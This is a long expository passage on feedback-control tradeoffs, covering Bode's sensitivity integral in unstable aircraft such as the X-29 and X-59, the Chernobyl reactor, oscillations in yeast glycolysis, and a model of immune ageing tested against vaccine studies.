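Balancing a stick on the hand shows the effect. If all the weight is at the top, the unstable pole is √(g/length), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so shorter sticks fall faster. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. The lowest possible peak in |S| is e^(π × pole / available bandwidth), which is 2.2 for a stick 1 metre long, 4.2 for 30 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres. At 12, L passes so close to −1 that a slightly late movement of the hand drops the stick.

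A stable plant avoids the extra sensitivity that instability imposes, but its designer still has to choose the frequencies at which feedback will amplify disturbances. Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy compared controllers for a reaction wheel, a flywheel that turns a satellite, in *What's New is What's Old*. As they raised the control bandwidth from 0.5 to 1.5 times its nominal value, the peak in |S| rose from 1.34 to 3.29. Faster control suppressed slow disturbances better but amplified those just above the control bandwidth more.

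On the SORCE satellite, launched in 2003 to study the Sun, noise from the star trackers fell in the frequency range that the control loop amplified. Engineers couldn't make the loop fast enough to move the amplification to frequencies above the noise, so they halved its bandwidth, and the satellite pointed more accurately. The theorem permits this because it conserves sensitivity, not the harm that disturbances cause. Amplification does little damage at frequencies where disturbances are weak, but it could become harmful if disturbances there grew stronger.

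### The X-29 on the back of an envelope

The same reasoning gives a limit for the X-29. Stein assumed a simple shape for |S|, which rises in proportion to frequency and reaches a peak M at Ω₁, the top of the range where the pilot needs good control. It stays at M up to the available bandwidth, Ωₐ, and equals 1 beyond it. The flat top keeps M as low as possible.

The area up to Ω₁ is Ω₁(ln M − 1), the area from Ω₁ to Ωₐ is (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln M, and the rest is zero. Together these must equal πp, which gives

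M = exp[(πp + Ω₁) / Ωₐ].

Stein used a pole of 6, an Ω₁ of 3 and an available bandwidth of 40 radians per second. The formula gives a peak of about 1.73.

Military rules require a phase margin of 45 degrees instead of specifying a peak. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can take, at the frequency where the size of L is 1, before it becomes unstable. A loop with peak M has a phase margin of at least 2 arcsin(1/(2M)), which is about 34 degrees for the X-29. The table shows how changing one figure affects the peak and this guaranteed margin.

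| Design | Peak in \|S\| | Guaranteed phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| Stein's figures for the X-29 | 1.73 | 34° |
| Ω₁ cut from 3 to 1 | 1.64 | 35° |
| Unstable pole halved to 3 | 1.36 | 43° |
| Available bandwidth doubled to 80 | 1.31 | 45° |
| Stable aircraft, with no unstable pole | 1.08 | 55° |

Accepting poorer control at low frequencies hardly helps, because over nine-tenths of the amplification is due to the instability and very little to suppressing slow disturbances. Buying hardware with twice the available bandwidth would just about meet the rule. The conservation law would still fix the integral at 18.8, but the same amplification would be spread over twice the frequency range.

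No such hardware was available, and several design teams argued for years about why none of them could meet the specification. Stein later said that a quick calculation with Bode's integral at the start would have prevented the arguments. The aircraft flew only because officials relaxed the rules. It then completed 374 flights without an accident, despite having a margin below the standard. Stein concluded that, as a rule of thumb, available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, whereas the X-29's was less than seven times.

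Some engineers now include this kind of check in early design. In *Controller Agnostic Design Metrics for Stochastic Disturbance Rejection*, Bahia Monteiro, Kolmanovsky and Cesnik (2024) estimate, before a controller is designed, how often random disturbances would push a system past its design limits. They assume a shape for the sensitivity function and require it to obey Bode's integral.

### NASA's second look

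Stein's figure of 40 radians per second is about right, but his reasons for it were wrong. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked it against detailed NASA models of the X-29. Stein had attributed the figure to the computers' sampling rate and to bending of the fuselage, which he thought began at about 40 radians per second. The bending actually began at about 70 radians per second. The computers ran at 80 cycles per second and alternated between two control tasks, so each task got 40 samples per second, which was still enough to handle signals well above 40 radians per second.

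The main limit was the slow response of the hydraulic actuators, which had a pole at 20.2 radians per second. In one model, the actuators, airframe and basic controller together had an available bandwidth of about 25. Adding the sensor and filters lowered it to 16. The designers then added lead compensation, a circuit that offsets some of the lag, which raised the bandwidth to about 40.

Stein had described available bandwidth as a property of the hardware, which no controller could change, but Grauer found that it depends partly on the controller. Stein's claim that no controller could have achieved a lower peak is therefore too strong, because he took the available bandwidth of 40 as given. Bode's integral still held. At all three stages, Grauer computed the area numerically and got 9.5872, which is π times the model's unstable pole of 3.0517.

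The real aircraft was also less robust than Stein's curve suggests. For a pole of 5.1, the formula gives a peak of 1.6, but the main control system had a peak of 2.7 and the backup had a peak of 2.0. Both had phase margins of about 35 degrees, so with the main system, an extra delay of about 43 milliseconds would have made the aircraft unstable.

Grauer also studied the X-59, a NASA jet designed to make a quieter sonic boom. Its structure starts to flex at about 33 radians per second, which left no room for the simple lead circuit used on the X-29, even though the X-59's unstable pole reaches only about 3.1, half the X-29's, and should be much easier to control. A designer who knew only the hardware might have guessed an available bandwidth of 25, but the detailed models were less robust than that guess implied.

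Grauer read the margins directly from 203 models covering the most unstable loading of the aircraft and found them adequate. However, NASA had already lowered the requirement from the general military standard to one suited to a research aircraft. Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits, and that engineers should still test detailed models during design.

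The X-59 has since flown well. Aerospace America reported in May 2026 that its first 16 flights had led only to small adjustments, such as resetting warnings that went off too readily. The aircraft first flew faster than sound on 5 June, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026).

### When the controls run out

An aircraft like the X-29 depends completely on its controller. If the controller fails, in Stein's words, "you eject or you die". The X-29 therefore had three digital computers that voted on each action. If each failed once in 10,000 hours, independently of the others, two would fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. This calculation does not apply to a design error that all three share, as the twin computers on Ariane 5 did, so the X-29 also carried three simpler analogue backups with different control laws.

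Even a controller that works perfectly can keep an unstable system steady only within limits. Suppose a deviation x grows at the rate px, where p is the system's unstable pole, and the controls can push back at a rate of at most U. Once x exceeds U/p, even the strongest correction cannot stop it from growing. Doubling p therefore halves the range of deviations from which the system can recover. Engineers call such a system locally stable because it recovers from small disturbances but not from large ones.

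Control surfaces also have a maximum speed, so larger movements reduce the available bandwidth. A surface that can turn at 50 degrees per second can swing back and forth by 1 degree at up to 50 radians per second, but by 10 degrees at only 5. For an aircraft with a pole of 3, the lowest possible peak in |S| would rise from about 1.2 for the small swing to 6.6 for the large one. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula assumes a linear loop, and an actuator at its limit (a saturated actuator) is not linear.

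Stein simulated the X-29 with limits on how fast its control surfaces could move. The simulated aircraft followed small commands, although it overshot them by about 100 per cent. With slightly larger commands, the control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the aircraft went out of control. A pilot who had flown it gently would have had little warning of how close it was to losing control.

Saab's Gripen fighter had this problem. A prototype crashed on landing on 2 February 1989, although it was only about half as unstable as the X-29 and its control hardware was apparently working. Once the actuators saturated, the control laws produced growing oscillations. Saab redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in August 1993, and it took a further redesign to fix the problem. A controller designed for lower available bandwidth handles large movements better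 but, by Bode's integral, handles small disturbances less well.

The danger in these crashes came from relying on the controller to make an unstable airframe safe. A stable aircraft with the same controller would have tended to recover on its own. Feedback doesn't make aircraft more dangerous in general, but it led people to build and fly aircraft that no pilot could control by hand.

Stein explains the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986 in similar terms. In its reactor, more steam in the cooling tubes strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. At full power, 3,200 megawatts of heat, other effects outweighed this one and the reactor was stable. At low power it was unstable, and the rules prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts.

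That night, as operators prepared for a test, the power fell to 30 megawatts. They brought it back to 200 by pulling out control rods, which slow the reaction when inserted, and automatic controls held it there. The pumps were sending in so much water that the steam disappeared, which weakened the reaction. Keeping the power up meant pulling out still more rods, until only six to eight remained in the core, though the rules required 30. The operators also switched off circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. The power stayed steady while the reactor moved towards a state its controls could not handle.

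When the test cut off steam to a turbine, steam built up in the reactor. The controller drove in all its rods at full speed, but power still rose to an estimated 300,000 megawatts, about a hundred times the normal maximum. Stein estimated from the final rise that the reactor had an unstable pole of 1.5 to 2 per second, equivalent to balancing a ten-foot stick. This instability was much milder than the X-29's, but the rods were too few and far too slow to control it.

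Stein based this account on notes from a 1986 seminar and called it very simplified. It leaves out a flaw that later investigations stressed. The rods had graphite sections at their lower ends, so inserting a fully withdrawn rod at first strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. That part of the disaster was a failure of the defence itself, unrelated to Bode's integral.

### Ways round the integral

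Engineers have extended the theorem beyond Bode's single loop. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* covers plants with several inputs and outputs, where the total is conserved across all the channels together, so a designer may be able to move sensitivity between channels as well as between frequencies. A companion paper derives a version for controllers that act at separate moments, as digital ones do.

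In *Bode's Integral Theorem and Flight Control*, Lavretsky and Wise drop the condition on how fast L must fall. The total then equals the difference between the system's poles without feedback and with it. The controller affects the poles with feedback, so the total now depends on the design. The paper illustrates the formula with data from the X-29.

Other methods avoid the limit by breaking one of the theorem's assumptions. Feedforward control measures a disturbance directly and cancels it without waiting for an error to appear. Many headphones do this with an extra microphone on the outside of the ear cup. Feedforward can reduce noise without raising |S| at other frequencies because it acts outside the feedback loop. But it works only for disturbances that the designer knew to measure, and it needs an accurate model. If the headphones' estimate of the noise reaching the ear is 10 per cent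 too low, about 10 per cent of the noise remains. Feedforward alone can't stabilize an unstable aircraft, because any deviation it misses will grow.

Preview goes further by measuring a disturbance before it arrives. If an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second has a sensor that detects gusts 100 metres ahead, its controller has half a second to act before the gust hits. A loop that responds only to errors can't act that early. But the aircraft then needs a sensor that works in all weather, and a false reading could make it swerve to avoid a gust that isn't there.

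The theorem does not cover a nonlinear controller, which might respond gently to small errors and sharply to large ones. The designer of such a controller also can't analyse the loop by treating each frequency separately. *Nonlinear Bode Diagrams for MIMO Systems via IQCs* (2026) develops a substitute for that analysis, but the substitute may not exist unless a repeating input produces an output that repeats with the same period. This property required a proof even for the paper's own example, a disk with an off-centre weight. No control law can make an actuator push harder or faster than its limits allow.

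Sophisticated controllers can also undermine the voting between computers. Stein considers an adaptive controller, which adjusts itself as it learns about the aircraft. Three computers running it would each learn from slightly different sensor readings, and their outputs would drift apart until they disagreed by more than any fixed limit, even though nothing had broken. Engineers can link the computers to keep them in step, but then the links must also be extremely reliable.

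Ruth and colleagues think the only real remedy for an unstable aircraft is often better hardware, meaning faster actuators, faster sampling or tighter control of where the weight sits. They compared three airframes and found that, as the instability grew, keeping the aircraft stable used up almost all of the designer's freedom, leaving little for resisting gusts or following commands more quickly.

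Bode's integral conserves sensitivity across frequencies within a feedback loop, not vulnerability across all kinds of threat. An engineer who lowers the X-29's response to slow gusts must raise its response to faster ones, but the theorem does not imply that the aircraft becomes more vulnerable to bird strikes, engine fires or sabotage. Similarly, a stronger windscreen does not worsen the aircraft's response to gusts, except perhaps through its weight. To argue from the theorem that protecting a ruler against revolt must increase the risk of a coup, one would first have to show that both threats act through the same loop, as fast and slow versions of one disturbance, and that the loop is close enough to linear. Otherwise, the argument must rest on a limited budget or on some harm that the protection itself causes.

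## Yeast cells: steady energy supply at the price of oscillation

A yeast cell has to use feedback to steady the reactions that supply its energy, and those reactions also use up some of that energy. This makes its task harder than that of the X-29's computers, which did not have to generate their own electricity.

Cells carry energy in a small molecule called ATP. They make some of it through glycolysis, a chain of reactions that breaks down glucose. For each molecule of glucose, the cell uses two molecules of ATP in the early steps and makes four in the later ones. The early steps require ATP because some of the intermediate compounds hold more energy than glucose, and ATP supplies the difference. Chemists call a process that needs its own product autocatalytic.

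ATP also inhibits two of the enzymes that produce it, phosphofructokinase near the start of the chain and pyruvate kinase at the end. Both slow down when ATP is plentiful and speed up when it runs short.

Since the 1960s, biologists have seen the chemicals in yeast glycolysis rise and fall rhythmically, and they have disagreed about why. In dense suspensions of cells, the period is about 36 seconds. *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency* (Chandra, Buzi and Doyle, 2011) argued that the oscillations are a side effect, because a cell that holds its ATP very steady with few, simple enzymes ends up close to oscillating.

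### A model with two variables

Chandra and colleagues reduced the chain to two quantities, the amount of ATP (y) and a single pool of intermediate compounds (x). The first enzyme uses glucose and ATP to make x at a rate V₁. The second turns x into ATP at a rate V₂, and the rest of the cell uses ATP at a rate 1 + δ. This gives

dx/dt = V₁ − V₂

dy/dt = −qV₁ + (q + 1)V₂ − (1 + δ)

with

V₁ = 2y^a / (1 + y^(2h)) and V₂ = 2kx / (1 + y^(2g)).

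The units are such that y, V₁ and V₂ all equal 1 when demand is normal.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | Extra demand for ATP |
| q | ATP spent for each molecule gained overall (1 in glycolysis) |
| a | How strongly ATP speeds up the first reaction, as one of its ingredients |
| h | How strongly ATP inhibits the first enzyme |
| k | Speed of the later reactions, which depends on how much enzyme the cell has and how efficient it is |
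| g | How strongly ATP inhibits the second enzyme |

Suppose demand rises by a small amount δ and stays there. Once the cell settles, the intermediates are no longer building up or running down, so V₁ = V₂, and the second equation reduces to V₁ = 1 + δ. The first reaction has to speed up by exactly the extra demand. Near the normal state, a small change Δy in ATP changes V₁ by (a − h)Δy, so

Δy = −δ / (h − a).

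ATP settles 1/(h − a) below normal for each unit of extra demand. Stronger inhibition of the first enzyme reduces this steady-state error.

The inhibition can't be as strong as the cell likes, however. When ATP falls, the first enzyme speeds up, and the first thing it does is spend more ATP. The correction makes the shortage worse until the later reactions catch up. In the equations for small deviations, this effect pushes ATP further from normal at a rate q(h − a). Two effects work against it, the draining of the intermediate pool at rate k and the inhibition of the second enzyme, which contributes g(1 + q). Deviations die out only if these two are larger together, so that

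h − a < (k + g(1 + q)) / q.

The inhibition must also be strong enough that h is greater than a. Otherwise, extra ATP speeds up its own production and its level keeps rising.

Since the error is 1/(h − a), the upper limit on h − a puts a floor under it:

steady-state error > q / (k + g(1 + q)).

At the floor, the model goes into sustained oscillation. This is a failure of the defence itself, because the same inhibition that kept ATP steady also causes the oscillation.

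### A second control point

When a = q = 1 and k = 3, h − a must stay below 3 if ATP inhibits only the first enzyme (g = 0). If ATP also inhibits the second enzyme with strength g = 1, the limit rises to 5.

| h | Steady-state error | ATP inhibits the first enzyme only (g = 0) | ATP inhibits both enzymes (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | settles | settles |
| 3 | 0.50 | settles | settles |
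| 4 | 0.33 | oscillates | settles |
| 5 | 0.25 | oscillates | settles |
| 6 | 0.20 | oscillates | oscillates |

If demand rises by 10 per cent, ATP settles at least 3.3 per cent below normal in a cell with one control point. With two, the shortfall can shrink to nearly 2 per cent. The second control point damps the swings, which lets the cell inhibit the first enzyme more strongly. Its effect on the error is only indirect, since g does not appear in 1/(h − a).

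A second control point also protects the cell when enzymes are scarce. Suppose h is 3 and a shortage of enzymes cuts k from 3 to 1. With one control point, the limit on h − a falls from 3 to 1, and the cell, whose h − a is 2, starts to oscillate. With two, the limit falls only to 3, so the cell stays steady. When a and q are both 1, keeping h − 1 below 2g makes the model stable for every value of k. Chandra and colleagues say that most estimates for real cells satisfy this condition. Meeting it is useful because enzyme levels vary unpredictably from cell to cell.

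Raising k requires more enzyme or better enzyme, and raising h and g requires more elaborate enzymes, which take more of the cell's resources to build. Lowering q would also help, but the chemistry of the pathway more or less fixes it. The floor is therefore partly a fixed-budget tradeoff. A cell that puts more resources into its enzymes can have steadier ATP without oscillating, just as faster actuators would have eased the X-29's problem.

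### Would a cleverer controller do better?

The floor applies to a simple kind of feedback, in which inhibition depends only on the current ATP level and has constant strength. Evolution might have found something better, so Chandra and colleagues replaced the constant h with a general controller that senses ATP and acts on the first enzyme. The controller can be as complex as one likes, with its own memory and internal steps, as long as it is linear, does not change over time, responds only to the past and keeps the system stable.

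They then looked for a kind of signal that no such controller can correct. Imagine that the activity of the first enzyme grows exponentially, as e^(st). The early steps spend more and more ATP, and the later steps return more and more, but always with a delay. At one particular growth rate, s = k/q, the spending and the returns cancel exactly, so the enzyme has no effect on ATP. Engineers call this number a zero of the system, written z. A theorem from complex analysis, the maximum modulus theorem, says that a stable system must respond to some steady oscillation at least as strongly as it does to this growing signal. It follows that, for some rhythm of demand, ATP must swing by at least

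q / (k + qg)

for each unit of demand, whatever the controller.

The sensitivity function S has a similar limit. The peak of |S| is at least |(z + p)/(z − p)|, where p is the rate at which ATP would diverge without control. The table gives these limits for a = q = 1.

| k | g | Floor on steady-state error, constant feedback | Floor on the largest ATP swing, any linear controller | Floor on the peak in \|S\|, any linear controller |
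|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.62 |

Self-fuelling also tightens Bode's integral by weighting each frequency ω by z/(z² + ω²). This weight is small once ω is well above z, so amplification there hardly counts towards the total, and the loop has to offset most of its suppression with amplification at frequencies below about k/q. Chemistry sets this usable range in glycolysis, as hardware did for the X-29, and the range narrows if the cell uses more ATP up front or has slower enzymes. If q were 0, z would be infinite, and the cell could make its steady-state error arbitrarily small without oscillating.

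The proof does not rule out every way of avoiding the tradeoff. Intermediate compounds can also regulate the enzymes, and one of them seems to activate the second enzyme. In the model, this activation has the same effect as raising k, but only until the enzyme reaches its maximum rate.

Real enzymes are not linear either. Siami, Motee and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Autocatalytic Pathways*, kept the nonlinear equations and allowed nonlinear controllers that respond to the intermediates as well as to ATP. They found the same lower bound, q/(k + qg), for the square root of the ratio of total squared deviation in ATP to total squared disturbance. Chandra and colleagues' result was evidently not an artefact of treating the cell as linear.

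Siami and colleagues also replaced the single pool of intermediates with a chain. With q = 1, g = 0 and five steps, each as fast as the original single step, the floor is almost seven times as high. For long chains, the floor rises in proportion to the number of steps. Here too, the cell can trade steadiness for simpler enzymes by using a longer chain.

### Other systems that run on their own product

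An earlier paper by Chandra, Buzi and Doyle, *Linear Control Analysis of the Autocatalytic Glycolysis System*, compares glycolysis to a power plant whose machinery runs on the energy it produces. Siami and colleagues proved a version of their limit for a broad class of self-fuelling chains. Their proof's main condition is, in effect, that the chain must return more product than it takes to start it, as any useful power plant does. The proof also assumes that every intermediate drains away at the same rate and that the controller acts only where the product re-enters the chain.

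In the doctoral thesis *Limits and Tradeoffs in the Control of Autocatalytic Systems*, Chandra (2013) found a similar pattern in a model of ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins and are partly made of protein themselves. Stronger feedback made the levels of ribosomes and other proteins less sensitive to 10 per cent changes in the model's parameters, but it also narrowed the range of production rates at which those levels settled smoothly.

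### Shocking yeast cells

If the theory is right, cells should be most prone to oscillate when k is low. To lower it, Chandra and colleagues grew yeast on ethanol instead of glucose, which leads the cells to make less of the enzymes for glycolysis. Fluorescent tags on two of the intermediate enzymes confirmed the drop, with median levels 29 and 44 per cent lower than in cells grown on glucose.

They held the cells in a tiny flow chamber and switched the liquid to one containing glucose and cyanide. The cyanide blocks respiration, the cell's other main source of ATP. Every three seconds they measured the natural glow of NADH, a compound whose level rises and falls with glycolysis. Some cells oscillated briefly before settling. When the cells had also been starved beforehand, about 30 per cent did so, with a period close to the familiar 36 seconds. Cells grown on glucose did not oscillate.

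The theory predicts a difference in that direction, but the comparison changed more than k. The ethanol-grown cells faced both sudden sugar and the loss of respiration. The glucose-grown cells already had sugar and only lost respiration, so a milder shock could explain their smoother response. The experiment also did not vary q, h or g. Chandra and colleagues suggested mutating the enzymes to change the feedback, which would be a much better test.

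None of the cells kept oscillating, even after heat shock or a shortage of amino acids. Chandra and colleagues took this as a sign that an intact cell is robust. At the time, sustained oscillations were known only from dense suspensions and from extracts. Extracts are the contents of broken cells, and in them enzymes are dilute and k is low. Chandra's thesis adapted the model to a classic experiment in which researchers pumped extract through a stirred tank. The chemical concentrations were steady at low flow, oscillated at medium flow and were steady again at high flow. The model reproduced this pattern with k set to 0.2. This is weak support for the model, since the pattern had been known for decades and Chandra was free to choose the parameters.

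*Targeting aldolase A in hepatocellular carcinoma* describes a more direct way to disrupt the middle of the pathway. The researchers depleted liver cancer cells of aldolase, one of the enzymes between the early and late steps. At first these cells had about as much ATP as normal ones. Six hours after receiving fresh nutrients, they had much less, and an intermediate compound had built up. The early steps had kept using ATP that the later steps could not replace.

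The cells ran low on energy instead of oscillating, which is a different failure from the one in Chandra and colleagues' model. *The return of metabolism*, a 2025 review of glycolysis, describes something similar in yeast. A more detailed model had predicted two stable states, one with normal growth and one in which the early steps of glycolysis run faster than the later ones and ATP stays very low. Experiments then found both kinds of cell in the same population, and more sugar does not help those in the second state.

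### Lone cells that do oscillate

In 2012, Gustavsson and co-authors were the first to report sustained oscillations in isolated yeast cells. About 40 per cent of their cells oscillated, but only within a certain range of flow rates and cyanide concentrations. Chandra discusses this result in a thesis and concedes that the experiments reported there may have missed the range, because they used the fastest flow that would not dislodge the cells.

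In *Live Cell Imaging Reveals pH Oscillations in Saccharomyces cerevisiae During Metabolic Transitions*, Dodd and Kralj (2017) made yeast oscillate without cyanide. They let the yeast settle in a closed tube for a few hours, pressed the cells under a gel and added glucose. Up to 91 per cent oscillated, each at its own pace. Cells from the same kind of batch did not oscillate in a drop of liquid without the gel.

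These experiments undermine the idea that intact cells have evolved to avoid sustained oscillation. They are consistent with the bound, which allows a cell to oscillate whenever its feedback is too strong for its enzymes, but they suggest that the two-variable model leaves out something important. Dodd and Kralj found that the acidity inside the cells oscillated too, and that the oscillations stopped when they blocked the pump that expels acid. When they forced the acidity up and down from outside, NADH followed.

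Later models have added some of the missing chemistry. The model in Chandra's thesis includes acetaldehyde, a by-product that passes between cells, and reproduces how oscillation depends on cell density and flow. Chandra also finds that diverting some of the sugar into glycerol makes the pathway more stable but yields less ATP. *Emergence of collective oscillations in adaptive cells* describes a model in which isolated cells can either keep oscillating or stop, and experiments have found both.

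### Are the oscillations good for anything?

Some biologists think the oscillations have a function. *Modelling chronotaxicity of cellular energy metabolism* cites evidence that they help a cell keep ATP high relative to ADP, its spent form. In the model in *Glucose Oscillations Can Activate an Endogenous Oscillator in Pancreatic Islets*, slower oscillations in glycolysis, with a period of about five minutes, drive bursts of electrical activity in the pancreatic cells that release insulin. Dodd and Kralj suggest that in yeast the oscillations may act as a governor, slowing glycolysis as it restarts so that harmful by-products of respiration don't overwhelm the cell.

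There is also evidence that oscillation can be harmful. Chandra, Buzi and Doyle's earlier paper cites work suggesting that oscillations in heart cells may contribute to irregular heartbeats. In Dodd and Kralj's experiment, cells that oscillated for longer took longer to produce their first bud, with a correlation of 0.61, but the experiment did not show that the oscillation caused the delay.

Chandra and colleagues' mathematics explains how a pathway could come to oscillate without gaining anything from it. It can't settle whether the oscillations have a function, because a side effect can later acquire a use, as may have happened in the pancreas. The case for a function is weaker in yeast. *The return of metabolism* suggests that oscillations might help cells form communities, but says that the benefit to an isolated cell is unclear.

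## The ageing immune system and the dividing cell

The human immune system is the closest case in biology to a defence trained on past attacks. Natural selection shaped it over many generations, as it did the feedback in yeast glycolysis, but the immune system also adapts within a single lifetime, because each infection changes the mix of cells that respond to the next one.

Two kinds of white blood cell, B cells and T cells, carry receptors that bind to foreign molecules. The body assembles each receptor at random from gene segments, so a newly made, or naive, cell may fit a germ that the person has never met. When such a germ arrives, the cells that fit it multiply. Some of their descendants are short-lived effector cells, which clear the infection, and others are long-lived memory cells, which respond faster if the germ returns. The body keeps the total number of B and T cells roughly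 constant, so a growing stock of memory cells may leave less room for naive ones.

### A model that fills up with memory

Stromberg and Carlson (2006), in *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence*, simulated this competition for room. Immunosenescence is the decline of immunity with age, and Carlson is the physicist who developed HOT with Doyle. Their model places receptors and germs on a two-dimensional map, and a cell binds a germ more strongly the closer together they lie. During an infection the germ multiplies exponentially until there are enough effector cells to remove it. The loss from the infection is the amount of germ, A, added up over time:

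L = ∫ A dt.

In one example, a first infection caused a loss of 8,860, and a second infection with the same germ caused a loss of 1,525, about a sixth as much.

Between infections, the body tops up its naive cells (N) until they and the memory cells (M) reach a fixed total:

N + M = R, with R = 33,000.

Memory cells don't die off in the model, so each one that an infection adds takes the place of a naive cell.

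The simulation started with only naive cells and ran through 400 infections, drawn from 36 germs, a few common and many rare. After each infection, Stromberg and Carlson calculated the expected loss from the next one, averaged over all 36 germs weighted by how likely each was. The expected loss fell until about the 250th infection and then rose. The spread of losses around the average grew throughout, most sharply near the end, when hardly any naive cells were left and a rare germ could cause a catastrophic loss.

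The average loss per infection can fall even as protection against new germs gets worse. Suppose that 80 per cent of infections are repeats, with a loss of 1,525 each, and the rest are new, with a loss of 8,860 each. The average loss is 2,992. Later, 95 per cent are repeats, but a new infection does twice as much damage because naive cells are scarcer. The average falls to 2,335. If naive cells become so scarce that a new infection does ten times the original damage, the average rises to 5,879, even with 95 per cent of infections still repeats.

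This is a fixed-budget tradeoff, since a larger R would leave more naive cells after the same infections. But the late stage differs from Carlson and Doyle's forest, which is fragile at the point where its expected loss is lowest. The simulated immune system passes through its best state and keeps adapting until it does worse even on average. Its fragility in old age comes partly from adapting too much, which Stromberg and Carlson call overspecialization.

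The model makes two assumptions that may not hold in real bodies. It assumes that the body can always make new naive cells when there is room for them, and that the 36 germs are so far apart on the map that memory of one never helps against another. The timing also depends on the chosen parameters, so the 250th infection doesn't correspond to any particular age.

### Do memory cells crowd out naive ones in people?

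Cytomegalovirus (CMV) offers a natural test of whether the body has limited room for memory T cells. Roughly half of adults carry this herpesvirus, which usually causes no symptoms and stays in the body for life. The body builds up an unusually large stock of memory T cells against it, a process immunologists call memory inflation. *The (gradual) rise of memory inflation* (Klenerman, 2018) reports that these cells keep working. *Role of the Virome in Vaccine-Induced Immunization* puts them at up to half of all memory CD8 T cells, which kill infected cells, and up to 30 per cent of memory CD4 T cells, which help other immune cells respond. If room is limited, CMV carriers should cope worse with new germs.

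*Nonlinear Aging of the Human TCR Repertoire* (Lange, Attermann and colleagues, 2026) draws on T-cell receptor data from 5,052 people without cancer. Receptor diversity fell with age, 2.3 times as fast after 50 as before. Carriers of cytomegalovirus (CMV) had less diverse receptors than non-carriers, and carriers aged 51 to 60 had diversity similar to that of non-carriers aged 71 to 80.

That could be crowding, but the measure of diversity also falls when a few families of identical cells grow very large, even if no other family disappears. Lange and colleagues also looked at individual cell types in another 981 people and found that naive CD8 cells declined with age whether or not people carried CMV.

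A likely reason is that the thymus, the organ where T cells mature, shrinks with age and produces fewer new ones. Naive T cells would then become scarcer even in someone who never had an infection. *Systematic review and quantitative meta-analysis of age-dependent human T-lymphocyte homeostasis* (Kulesh, Peskov and colleagues, 2025) pooled 124 studies of healthy people and found that most T-cell counts in the blood fell fastest in the first ten years of life. Memory cells rose only slightly after about 50. This fits a dwindling supply of new cells better than a pool that slowly fills with memory cells, although the review excluded people known to have CMV, in whom crowding should be worst.

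The room may not be fixed, either. *Human T Cell Memory* describes the total number of lymphocytes (B cells, T cells and their relatives) as remarkably constant in adults, but adds that even a huge response to a new virus can occur without much loss of older memory. *Past Life and Future Effects* reports that the pool of CD8 cells in mice can grow with experience.

A more direct test of protection against new germs is to vaccinate people against one they have never met. Wagner, Garner-Spitzer and colleagues (2018), in *Age-related differences in humoral and cellular immune responses after primary immunisation*, gave a Japanese encephalitis vaccine to 30 people aged 61 to 78, and 47 per cent of them responded weakly or not at all. Nicoli, Clave and colleagues (2022), in *Primary immune responses are negatively impacted by persistent herpesvirus infections*, studied 137 people over 70 receiving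 their first vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis. CMV carriers had fewer naive CD4 cells than non-carriers, and their antibodies peaked later and at a lower level. Yet their T cells responded equally well to the chickenpox virus, which most people of that age met in childhood.

Stromberg and Carlson's model predicts this pattern, in which protection is weaker against new pathogens but not familiar ones, though the pattern doesn't hold for every vaccine. *CMV-associated T cell and NK cell terminal differentiation does not affect immunogenicity* found no such weakness with ChAdOx1, the Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. *The Reduced Immunogenicity of Zoster Vaccines in CMV-Seropositive Older Adults* found that shingles vaccines, which boost old memory of the chickenpox virus, produced weaker responses in older CMV carriers, the opposite of what crowding alone would predict. A 2022 review,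 *Indirect effects of cytomegalovirus infection*, describes similarly conflicting results for influenza vaccines and notes that most studies adjusted only for age and sex.

The COVID-19 pandemic exposed nearly everyone to a new virus. In *Latent CMV makes older adults less naïve*, Pawelec (2022) points out that the mRNA vaccines prevented serious illness and death even in the oldest people. These people must therefore still have had naive cells that fitted the virus, which suggests that few people reach the model's final state, in which almost no naive cells remain. Pawelec suspects that decades of work with weak vaccines made researchers too pessimistic about old age. Extra doses can also make up for some of the decline. In *Factors Determining Immunological Response to Vaccination against Tick-Borne Encephalitis Virus*, older people reached the same antibody level after four doses as people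 35 years younger did after three.

Ageing can also weaken responses to familiar germs. Hicks and Jackaman (2026), in *Multi‐Omics Comes of Age*, review a study by Gong and co-authors that compared adults aged 25 to 35 with others aged 55 to 65. Fewer of the older group responded strongly to influenza vaccines, although nearly all adults have met influenza before. Their memory CD4 cells worked differently, which probably made them less helpful to the B cells that produce antibodies. Neither CMV nor chronic inflammation explained the difference. Stromberg and Carlson's model cannot reproduce this effect, because its memory cells never deteriorate. Older people do seem especially vulnerable to new infections, as the model predicts, but crowding is probably only a modest part of the reason.

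Old memory can also protect against new strains. According to *Cross-neutralisation of viruses of the tick-borne encephalitis complex following tick-borne encephalitis vaccination*, the vaccine leads people to make antibodies that also neutralize related viruses. On Stromberg and Carlson's map, these viruses would lie close enough together for the same cells to bind them.

Stromberg and Carlson note that in some other cases vaccination may make people more susceptible to a similar disease. That is a failure of the defence itself, as is autoimmune disease, in which immune cells attack the body. Vaccination can increase susceptibility when antibodies against one virus help a related virus enter cells. *Omsk Hemorrhagic Fever Virus and Powassan Virus Infections*, a 2026 study, looked for this effect in mice vaccinated against tick-borne encephalitis and did not find it.

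### Fragile steps in the cell cycle

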